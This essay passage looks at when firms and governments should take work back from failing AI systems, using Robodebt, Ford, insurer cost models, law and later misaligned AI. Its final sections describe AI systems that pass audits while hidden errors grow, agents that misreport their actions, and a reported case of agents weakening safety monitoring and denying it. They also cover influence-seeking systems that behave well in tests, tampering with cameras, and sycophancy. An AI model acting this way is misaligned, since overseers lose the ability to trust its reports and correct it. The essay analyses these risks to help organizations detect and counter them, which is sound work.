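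Public distrust can still be a cost, and Banerjee and colleagues include it in the AI's risk as damage to reputation. If customers leave because they don't want an AI deciding their claims, the insurer loses their business whether or not their objection is fair. But in this example, taking the work back would cost $160,000 a month in lost savings and extra mistakes, so the insurer would have to be losing at least that much monthly profit from departing customers to justify it.

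In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting handlers correct some of the AI's decisions might therefore keep an organization from taking work back unnecessarily, but the handlers could also make good decisions worse.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows how long an organization can keep using a failing system after people inside it have identified the fault. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme demanded that people repay welfare benefits they had supposedly received in error. It used fixed rules rather than learning from data, so nobody could expect a better model to solve the problem.

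According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported. Those who failed to do so received a demand for money.

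If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the system would assume an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student truthfully reported earning nothing.

Officials had previously worked out overpayments by hand from people's actual fortnightly income, according to *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023). Greggery was senior counsel assisting the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. The table draws mainly on the inquiry's findings as set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

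| Date | What people in government learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advised that averaging might not comply with the law. Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those worked out by hand. | Human Services went on developing the plan. |
| February to March 2015 | A brief told the social services minister that the plan needed new legislation. | The proposal that went to cabinet ministers did not mention averaging or the need for legislation. |
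| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed. | A written brief on the results did not go to the head of Human Services. |
| 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her managers about the process. | Human Services automated the scheme and expanded it. |
| January 2017 | After heavy public criticism, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice. | The department dropped the request when its permanent head returned. |
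| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging was unlawful. | The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging. |
| August 2018 | Social Services received draft advice on averaging from an outside law firm. | It did not urgently tell Human Services. |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advised that the method broke the law. | In November, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. |

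The 2014 comparison was the kind of baseline that many organizations lack. It doesn't show how large the differences were, but it gave Human Services a strong reason to investigate before delegating the work. Good measurement did not stop the officials who wanted the savings from carrying on.

The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned the scheme or revised it drastically at the beginning of 2017. Human Services paused it that January and made repairs. The minister then in charge had officials add a manual step before the system calculated a debt from averages. The department also hired many temporary workers to answer enquiries because the online service had failed, but the system still calculated the debts. None of these changes removed the fault, which was calculating debts from averages.

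Outside checks failed partly because officials misled the reviewers. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Social Services concealed critical information about its legal advice. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme met legal requirements, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. Consultants from PricewaterhouseCoopers had also nearly finished a report criticising the scheme, but Human Services never took delivery of it.

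### Why Robodebt continued

Savings were a large part of the reason for not stopping. Ministers had promised them in the budget, and the Royal Commission found that the focus on meeting those promises meant stopping was never an option. The minister in charge in 2017 believed the cabinet's decision bound him, and one official described a fear of delivering bad news.

Escalation of commitment fits some of the evidence. Renée Leon, who became head of Human Services in September 2017, had not helped to create the scheme, and she asked the department's chief lawyer more than once whether it was lawful. The lawyer assured her that it was, and the scheme ran for about another year and a half. The lawyer had not warned the previous leadership that the scheme's legal position was weak. According to the Royal Commission, honest advice to Leon would have raised the question of why nobody had given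 it in 2017. A new leader may therefore be less attached to a failing system but still depend on advice from people who have to defend it.

Some officials also deliberately deceived others, so escalation is only part of the explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four people it investigated, including the former head of Human Services and its chief lawyer, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

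Delay probably also made the mistake more expensive to reverse, as it had at the insurer, and more embarrassing to admit. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That averages roughly A$33 million for each month the scheme ran, which the government would later have to refund or cancel.

Legal challenges finally forced a decision. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought cases for two women in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services reduced the debt of one, a university student, to zero, which led to arguments over whether the court still needed to rule. Human Services could not do the same in the other case. After asking the Solicitor-General for advice, the government conceded shortly before the hearing. Lawyers Weekly reports that the inquiry found Human Services should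 have sought that advice earlier, and would have had reason to if Social Services had shared the law firm's advice in August 2018.

The scheme was a financial failure too. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, it was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but it cost government agencies A$971 million. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), which would not have covered the agencies' costs even if the government had kept it all. The government settled with victims for A$1.2 billion, a figure that appears to include refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation. It is unclear how much the scheme recovered in genuine overpayments.

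These sums leave out the worst harm. By July 2017, the minister in charge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would also help a private company decide when to stop. The report said that departments should document the assumptions behind expected savings and should not leave legal advice in draft for more than three months without recording why. The insurer could adopt a similar rule for its AI. Within three months of confirming a serious fault, a manager who didn't choose the system would either take the work back or record the monthly loss, the estimated chance of a fix and the date the insurer will stop waiting.

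## Carrying out the return and preparing for it in advance

An insurer that decides to take its claims back from an AI has to keep the AI working for a while, under tighter limits. If the insurer has dismissed all 20 of its handlers and needs three months to train new ones, switching the AI off immediately would create a backlog of 30,000 claims. Twenty new handlers could settle only as many claims as arrive each month, so clearing the backlog within a year would take another five people. Most claimants would probably prefer a 3% chance of a wrong decision to waiting months for any decision.

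### The order of the return

The insurer should first limit the harm the AI can still do. It could let the AI keep approving payments but have a person confirm every refusal. If the AI refuses 1,000 claims a month, rereading them at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. The reviewer should reach a decision before seeing the AI's reasons, to limit automation bias. Checking only refusals would miss underpayments, so the reviewer also needs to reread a sample of approved claims.

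Unusual claims should go back to people first, because each handler assigned to them can prevent more mistakes. In the earlier example, two handlers could prevent the AI's 35 extra mistakes on unusual claims, or about 17 each. The other 18 handlers would prevent the remaining 65, or fewer than four each. However, only experienced people can take the unusual claims.

Experienced people are also the only ones who can train newcomers, so their number limits the speed of the whole return. The insurer could look for them among former handlers, staff who moved to other departments and independent claims adjusters, and offer short contracts to those who don't want a permanent job. Each newcomer takes up half of a trainer's time for three months. The table shows a possible schedule if the insurer finds seven experienced people.

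| Months | What people do | Claims the AI still handles each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | One checks refusals, two settle unusual claims and four train eight newcomers | About 9,800 |
| 4 to 6 | Fifteen trained handlers share the work, and two or three of them train the last five newcomers | About 5,000 |
| 7 onwards | Twenty handlers settle all claims | None |

Even with seven experienced people, the return takes six months, twice as long as training one person.

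The newcomers should learn from files that people decided before the handover, because recent files contain the AI's mistakes. The insurer could also pay former handlers who don't want their jobs back to spend a day explaining their most difficult old cases. This would cost little and might recover some of the reasoning missing from the files.

The insurer also has to reconsider the AI's past refusals, a step that most organizations in Johnson and colleagues' study skipped. If the AI refused 12,000 claims in a year, rereading them all would take 2,000 hours and cost about $63,000. The insurer could start with the kinds of claims where its audits found the most mistakes. It should contact the claimants itself, because many people with a valid claim never complain. It won't be able to check some claims, for instance because the owner has already repaired the damaged kitchen, so it has to decide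 in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt.

All of this depends on records, so before telling the supplier that it is leaving, the insurer should copy every decision, the information the AI had at the time, and the version of the model that made it.

It should also write down what would have to change before it tries AI again. If each mistake costs $1,000, the AI breaks even at an error rate of 2.6%. The limit for a second attempt should be lower, because dismissing 20 handlers again would cost $300,000 in severance. To recover that within a year, the AI would have to save $25,000 a month, which requires an error rate of 2.35% or less. Unusual claims need a separate limit.

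### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford added about 350 experienced engineers over the three years to June 2026, after its AI quality tools disappointed the company. In TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought feeding its design requirements into AI would produce a high-quality product.

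Accounts of what the systems missed are vague. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* refers to defects that 900 AI cameras missed and experienced engineers caught, but that is the trade publication's wording, not Ford's. The executives talked more about design. A camera on the assembly line can check whether a worker has connected a hose, but it probably can't predict whether the hose will crack in three years.

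Poon blamed the loss of knowledge. Moore (2026) reports in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* that many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before Ford built what they knew into its AI systems. The insurer would face the same problem if it dismissed its handlers before recording how they judged suspicious fires.

Headlines about 350 rehired engineers overstate how many came back. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) explains that Ford rehired some of them and newly hired or promoted others, and that some of the outside recruits came from suppliers. Ford (2026) itself says it hired roughly 300 veteran engineers. It is unclear how many of them had worked there before.

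These engineers have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly reviews to look for weaknesses in a design before it reaches the factory. They also train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses a lot of AI. One vision system has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants and alerts workers to faults they can correct on the spot (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). Ford also added more than 100,000 AI-powered software tests, according to The Next Web. The company has given people more say over design and improved its AI, but it is unclear how much work people took back from AI.

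The evidence that this worked is Ford's place in a ranking by JD Power (2026), a market research company that asks buyers about problems in their first 90 days of ownership and adds data on repairs. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in 2026, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before. The industry average fell by only 17, from 192 to 175.

But Ford made many other changes in those years. It says it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, put those departments under one organization in 2023, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Its biggest gain was in infotainment, the screens and phone connections in the car. Ford attributes that gain to software, so it is hard to credit it to engineers who review hardware. Some of the 2026 models may also have been largely designed before most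 of the engineers arrived.

The survey also covers only the first 90 days. The Next Web reports that by late June 2026, Ford had issued 51 recalls that year covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than double the next manufacturer's total. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is fair, since many concern older vehicles. Ford (2026) also reported that its warranty costs fell in 2025. A better test of the engineers' contribution would compare vehicles whose designs they reviewed from the start with vehicles of the same age whose designs they didn't.

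### What remains after a system is gone

Ford kept its AI, but a system can affect an organization for years even after it is completely removed. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) calls what remains "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds, each with a question that an auditor could answer from evidence. The examples in the table apply the six kinds to the insurer.

| Kind of debris | Question to ask | Example at the insurer |
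|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the organization, even if the system never affected them? | Customers avoid the insurer after reading about wrongful refusals |
| Accountability | Can the organization name who is responsible for putting things right? | The claims department and the supplier each blame the other |
| Capability | Could staff do the task well without the system? | Nobody can assess a disputed fire |
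| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | A customer's file still carries a false fraud warning |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume the system's output exists? | Handlers can't open a file without a risk score |
| Equity | Are particular people still bearing harm from past decisions? | A family is still repaying a loan for repairs the policy covered |

Bad data left behind by the old AI is easy to overlook. If the insurer later trains a new AI on files containing false fraud warnings, the new system could learn to make the same mistakes. Handlers may also mistake a warning for a colleague's finding.

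Frimpong's best-documented example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit applications. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

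There is much less evidence for Frimpong's other case, a tool that Amazon built to score job applicants and dropped because it penalized women. Recruiters had looked at its scores, so the tool may have affected their later judgement, but no public record shows whether it did. Frimpong acknowledges this and treats the missing evidence as part of the problem, since organizations seldom publish what happens after they withdraw a system.

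Frimpong also proposes a 13-step procedure, from defining what triggers a withdrawal to recording the lessons. Each step requires documents that an auditor can inspect, such as an archive of the system's outputs, a comparison of working procedures before and after, and a register of corrections. Naming the person responsible for the remaining risk is the tenth step, which seems late. The insurer should name that person at the start, because someone has to make sure the other steps happen. Frimpong has not tested the procedure on a real withdrawal.

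Frimpong points out that firms have little reason to adopt it voluntarily, because they would have to produce evidence that others could use against them. A firm that did so honestly would also bear costs that its competitors avoided. Frimpong therefore expects it to spread mainly if regulators or large customers demand it. Aviation offers a partial solution, because its reporting systems protect people who report mistakes in good faith from some of the consequences. An insurer could protect its employees this way, but it can't protect itself from lawsuits.

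### Preparing before the handover

The return would be easier if the insurer delegated in stages. It could start with small water damage claims and hand over the next group only once the AI had matched the baseline on the first. It could also delay dismissals. Keeping ten spare handlers for six months would cost $300,000, as much as recruiting and training ten new ones, so the insurer should do this only if it expects to need them. Keeping them for two months would cost $100,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is more than one in three. Two months is long enough to discover that a system is disastrous, but not that it is slightly bad.

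After the dismissals, the insurer could retain four specialists for a total of $20,000 a month. Two would settle the unusual claims and pay for themselves by preventing mistakes. The other two would handle 1,000 randomly chosen routine claims a month without AI, at a cost of $240,000 over two years. If having these two ready to train others shortened a later return by three months, it would avoid $120,000 in losses, only half their cost. The holdout they provide and the claims they can settle when the AI breaks down would have to be worth the other $120,000.

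Singh and colleagues list other forms of regular work without AI that organizations use, including settings where nobody may use AI, a minimum number of cases that newcomers handle before they get access, and a rule that staff commit to a judgement before consulting the AI. They mention that Shell, the energy company, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. Framing the problem is probably the most useful part to practise for someone who will one day have to settle claims alone.

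The insurer could test these preparations with a quarterly drill in which it turns the AI off for a day. About 480 claims arrive on a working day, and four specialists would settle fewer than 100 of them. The drill would show whether they pick the most urgent claims, and whether the claims software works at all without the AI's output. Everyone should know what went wrong in the previous drill but, after the first few, not the date of the next one. The insurer can limit the harm to claimants by turning the AI back on in the evening to clear the remaining claims.

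The contract with the AI supplier also affects the cost of leaving, and the insurer can negotiate it most easily before signing. Three months' notice would cost $120,000, a quarter of what a year of fees would. The insurer should also ask for:

- the right to send the AI fewer claims and pay less, so that it can take work back in stages;
- a copy of all decisions and the information behind them, in a format its own software can read;
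- service at the same standard until the last day, with no forced change of model in the final months;
- help with questions about old decisions after the contract ends.

A supplier may charge more for these terms. The right to reduce volumes is probably the most useful, because without it the insurer would pay twice for every claim that people took over.

### Evidence from pilots

Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position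 without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

Practice seems to affect precise control as well. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the gap.

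Claims handling mostly requires the kind of thinking that the 747 pilots found difficult. An insurer's drill should therefore include unfamiliar claims with missing or contradictory documents. A drill of 50 simple claims would test whether handlers remember the software, but not whether they can still judge a hard case. The insurer also shouldn't assume that a specialist with 20 years' experience can still do so if they haven't settled a claim alone since last year.

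### Whom to keep in practice

If practice is expensive, a firm has to choose who gets it. Singh and colleagues study this choice with a model of two periods. Both a worker's skill, s, and the AI's capability, α, measure how much of a standard workload they complete correctly, from 0 to 1. The AI fails with probability π, and the worker then does the job alone. The firm chooses h, the degree to which it involves the worker while the AI is working. Output at those times is:

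α + δh(s − α)

The constant δ reflects how much the worker's involvement changes the result. If the worker is less skilled than the AI, involvement lowers output now. The benefit comes in the next period, when the worker's skill is:

s₂ = s₁ + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s₁)

Here φ is the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting. Skill stays the same when the part in square brackets is zero, which happens at:

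h = γ/(φπ + γ)

In an example from Singh and colleagues' model (φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3), the firm has to involve workers at 57% of the maximum to preserve their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and at 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The model assumes that people learn partly by stepping in when the AI fails, so they get less practice when the AI is more reliable.

Suppose first that workers can't change employers. The firm then has a target for each worker's future skill, at which the value of a better fallback just covers the higher wage and the output lost now. In the same illustration, the AI's capability is 0.5 and its failure rate will fall from 45% to 35%. The target then works out at about 0.25, with these results for three workers:

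| Skill now | Best level of involvement | Skill in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0% | 0.33 |

The firm involves the least skilled worker most, because that person has the most to learn and costs the least to train to a useful level. It lets the most skilled worker's skills decline, since that worker will still be good enough.

Greater reliability weakens the reason to do any of this, and even a small gain could lead a firm to give up its fallback while the AI still fails often. If the future failure rate were 30% instead of 35%, the target would drop to about 0.08, and the firm would involve none of the three. A more capable AI that failed just as often would not change the firm's choice, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI isn't working.

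The pattern can reverse if workers can move between firms that pay the same wages. Workers then prefer jobs that build their skills, especially those who are already nearly as good as the AI, so a firm may involve its more skilled workers most to attract them. But if workers mostly ignore how much a job builds their skills, the firm invests less in those skills than it would if workers couldn't leave, because a competitor may get the benefit.

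The model fits unusual claims less well because it assumes that workers are worse than the AI when the AI is working. The insurer's handlers are better than the AI on these claims, so involving them has an immediate benefit. The model also assumes that the firm knows when the AI has failed. An outage is obvious, but nobody calls in a person when the AI confidently refuses a valid claim. An insurer that counted only outages would overestimate the AI's reliability and keep too few people practiced at handling claims.

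### Insuring the fallback

Customers usually can't see whether a firm has kept its staff in practice, so a firm that does may earn nothing extra for it. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) analyses a possible solution in which the firm promises to pay damages when an AI mistake gets past its staff. A firm with skilled staff expects to pay less often, so the promise costs it less.

Suppose doctors at two radiology groups check the work of an AI that is wrong on 3% of scans, and clients can prove half of the mistakes the doctors miss. Each group considers promising to pay clients $10,000 for every proven mistake. One group's doctors catch 80% of the AI's mistakes, so the promise would cost it an average of $30 a scan (0.03 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $10,000). The other group's doctors catch 30%, so the promise would cost it $105. If clients will pay $60 more per scan for the promise, only the first group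 gains by making it, so clients can infer which group's doctors catch more mistakes.

The promise is worth no more than the group can pay, so large promises need a liability insurer behind them. But if that insurer covers the whole amount and charges both groups the same premium, the promise costs them the same and no longer tells clients anything. An insurer can restore the difference by inspecting training logs, drills and staff rosters, and charging the better group less. In Bauer's model, the range of client stakes for which one promise can separate good firms from bad ones is at most proportional to:

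W + (1 + λ)qK

W is the firm's own capital, K is the most the insurer will cover, λ is the insurer's markup and q is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals the firm's true skill. With $2 million of capital, $10 million of cover and a 20% markup, the result is $2 million without an audit and $8 million if the audit succeeds half the time. Without an audit, even unlimited cover would not raise the result.

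This suggests that the recent growth of AI liability insurance won't by itself encourage firms to keep people in practice. Bauer reports that policies with eight-figure limits appeared in 2025 and 2026, while some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. It matters more whether the new insurers inspect their customers' fallback arrangements than how much they cover.

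The proposal is untested, and audits could undermine it. In Bauer's model, very precise audits can make the promise redundant, because clients who learn the results no longer need it. An auditor may also see that drills took place without learning whether anyone performed well. Finally, the proposal depends on clients being able to prove mistakes, which is difficult for someone whose insurance claim an AI has refused.

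### Legal duties to stop or leave

Some organizations have to prepare to stop using an AI system, whether or not preparing saves them money. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Article 28 requires them to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They have to document and test their plans, review them regularly, and be able to stop using a service without disrupting their business or lowering the quality of what they provide to customers. An EU insurer that bought its claims AI from a supplier would probably have this duty.

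An insurer could satisfy DORA with a plan to move the claims to another supplier's AI, even if it could not return the work to people. DORA requires exit strategies only for outside suppliers, so an insurer that built its own AI would not need one.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organization to suspend its use of a high-risk AI system, and to inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty is not yet in force. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation published on July 24, 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the rules for other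 high-risk systems will apply in 2028.

Many underperforming systems will fall outside the rule even then. In insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it probably doesn't cover an AI that settles home insurance claims for water damage. An AI can also be slower, more expensive and more often wrong than people without endangering anyone's rights.

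Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for how US federal agencies use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output could seriously affect people. An agency must have a plan to discontinue such a system if it performs badly, until the agency has fixed the problem. If the agency can't reduce the risk properly, it has to stop using the system. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days to document that they met the requirements, which include testing, monitoring and human oversight. They also have to publish any waivers.

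The deadline passed on April 3, 2026. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Some agencies had reclassified uses of AI. They may have done so because they found that the systems had no serious effect on anyone, or because it let them keep the systems without the required tests.

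## When the failing system is misaligned

A misaligned AI is harder to correct than a weak one, because it may do well on the measures an organization uses to look for mistakes. If training has rewarded an AI for passing checks, it may make more mistakes where auditors don't look than where they do.

### High scores and false reports

Suppose the insurer's AI makes 300 mistakes a month. An auditor could recognize 240 of them from the file, but the other 60 depend on information missing from the file, such as what a claimant said on the phone. The insurer reports the mistakes it finds, and the supplier retrains the AI until it makes 90% fewer of the recognizable ones. Audits then find a tenth as many mistakes as before, but the true total has fallen only to 84.

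These results encourage the insurer to delegate more. If the AI makes 50,000 decisions a month at the same error rates, it makes 420 mistakes, and no auditor could recognize 300 of them. Delegating might still be worthwhile, since people would make mistakes in those decisions too. The insurer can't tell, because its audits would look equally good either way.

All of this can happen with an AI that is merely weak, but with a misaligned one, the hidden mistakes may also increase. If nobody marks a refusal based on a phone call as wrong, retraining could push the AI towards refusing claims on that ground. Hidden mistakes might then rise from 60 to 200 a month while the audit results improve.

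The insurer could give the supplier only some of the mistakes it finds and use the rest to test the retrained AI. That would show whether the AI had learned a general lesson or only the corrected examples, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that auditors can't recognize. For those, the insurer needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. It could phone a random sample of refused claimants and ask what they had said.

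An AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself, often writes the only account of what it did. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in 2026 that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and that one of them had denied it.

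A false report doesn't prove that a system set out to deceive anyone. The system might write that it has finished a check because the reports it learned from usually end that way. The cause matters to whoever has to repair the system, but in either case the insurer can't rely on the report. Suppose the AI reports contacting builders about 300 claims last month, while the phone bill and the email server show contact on only 240. Rereading the files wouldn't reveal the 60 missing contacts, because the AI wrote the files. Comparing the two totals would reveal them in minutes, provided the AI can't edit the phone and email records.

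Comparisons like this work only for actions that leave a trace elsewhere. An AI can misreport why it refused a claim, which a phone bill would not show. Rao and colleagues list the identification of deceptive behavior as an unsolved problem in monitoring AI in use.

### One model in many firms

Firms that use the same model share its blind spots, whereas human handlers' blind spots vary. Suppose 50 insurers have each replaced 20 handlers with AI, and each has a 5% chance per year of discovering a fault so serious that the work must go back to people at once. If they use different models with unrelated faults, two or three insurers a year will need a total of about 50 handlers. If they all use one model, they will need none in most years, but about once in 20 years all 50 insurers will need a total of 1,000 handlers in the same week. The average is 50 a year in both cases. But if only 240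 experienced handlers are available to hire, the insurers using different models would nearly always find enough, while those sharing a model would fill less than a quarter of their vacancies.

A shared model also has an advantage, because firms can pool what they learn about it. Telling a 3% error rate from a 2% one takes about 3,800 checked claims handled by the AI and as many handled by people. Fifty insurers with similar claims could do that if each checked 76 of both kinds. The developer can also repair the fault for all of them on the same day. But the insurers would have to tell one another about their mistakes, and they have reasons not to. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained of a lack of shared information about incidents and about the components of AI models.

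### The argument that firms will correct bad systems

The main reason for optimism is that misaligned systems are bad for business. Customers leave a firm whose AI mistreats them, and firms drop a supplier whose model misbehaves. Nobody has to understand what the AI is pursuing, as long as somebody notices the results and can go elsewhere.

How well this works depends on the product. People use a chatbot every day and can switch to another in a minute. Insurance customers take much longer to learn how well their insurer handles claims. If one policy in 20 leads to a claim each year and the AI wrongly refuses 1% of claims, one customer in 2,000 has a reason to leave each year. Even if all of them left, the insurer could easily mistake the loss for ordinary turnover.

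Organizations can also use AI to correct AI. In the comments on Christiano's pessimistic 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned systems would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones, and would also reverse earlier damage, such as manipulation by websites that maximize clicks. He thought that if people had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, a long period of partial control is unlikely, because society would soon either correct its AI or lose control of it.

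### The argument that firms will correct only what they can see

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts in *What failure looks like* (2019) that for a while people will be able to correct failing systems by noticing that a measure has gone wrong, choosing a better one and restricting the worst behavior. But machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. Police forces, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports, and a system that tries enough strategies will find ways to discourage reports. As the systems become more complicated, people will need AI to choose the better measures too, and that AI will also be pursuing something easy to measure.

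Christiano doesn't expect an obvious moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that stopped using the systems would fall behind economically and militarily.

The essay also describes a danger from systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful. Testing for good behavior may therefore not remove influence-seeking systems, because behaving well during tests is also their best way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It could happen often, since influence is useful for many different goals. But training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goal before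 a system was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending.

People would still fix small failures as they occurred. Christiano worries that if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure to warn them and justify an expensive response. Meanwhile, people would depend more and more on the systems, until they could no longer recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off the failures, as one system after another encountered conditions unlike those in its training.

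The insurer faces a small version of this problem. It spends $20,000 a month to keep four specialists in practice, and they look less necessary each time the supplier fixes a fault quickly. After three years of quick fixes, a finance director could reasonably ask why the company still pays them. The fixes show that the supplier can handle the faults people have noticed, but they don't show what would happen if the insurer had to stop using the model entirely.

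### Losing control without a misaligned model

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies and governments even if no single AI pursues the wrong goal. According to the paper, these systems serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can vote or boycott a company, but much of their influence comes from being needed, and that influence would shrink if AI did the work.

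Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms in this direction, because a firm that insists on close human oversight would lose to one that doesn't. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can, which would make the replacement more likely. Political remedies might not help much. If governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed taxes on their work. Companies could also use their AI profits to influence the rules.

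An insurer's audit would not reveal this problem. Each AI could settle claims better than people did, so no firm would have an underperforming system to take work back from, yet people as a whole could still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose economy-wide metrics, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

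In some industries, the competitive pressure may be weaker than they suppose. Having handlers spend ten minutes reviewing each of the AI's decisions would cost the insurer $52,000 a month. With one claim a year for every 20 policies, that comes to 26 cents per policy per year, and hardly any customers would switch insurers over that. The pressure is much stronger where labor makes up most of the price, as in software or legal work.

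*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) takes the argument further by imagining an AI that always acts in people's interests. People would still hand over more and more decisions because it decides better than they do, and they would gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves. Judged only by its results, this AI never underperforms. Krook concludes that it would be a catastrophe, but this depends on the premise that no benefit can make up for lost autonomy. Many people who happily let software choose their route to work would presumably reject that premise. But the loss of skill would matter to them too if the AI later changed or failed.

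*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like Krook's and Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed human help, people would keep much of their influence. Such a stall is possible, but AI was still improving quickly in late 2026.

Christiano's own forecast is less bleak than the essay suggests. When Shulman asked whether an AI that people judged by video might tamper with the cameras, Christiano replied that the median outcome was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought most routes to tampering would involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could recognize, so training could discourage them, though this protection would eventually fail. An insurer could use the same idea by having an older, simpler model look for signs that a newer one was altering the insurer's records.

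The optimists and pessimists mostly agree that firms will correct failures they can see. They disagree about how many serious failures will be visible to someone with the power to act, and whether those failures will become visible before stopping is too expensive. None of them measured either. The episodes below all come from one company, OpenAI, but they show which kinds of warning it acted on.

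### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

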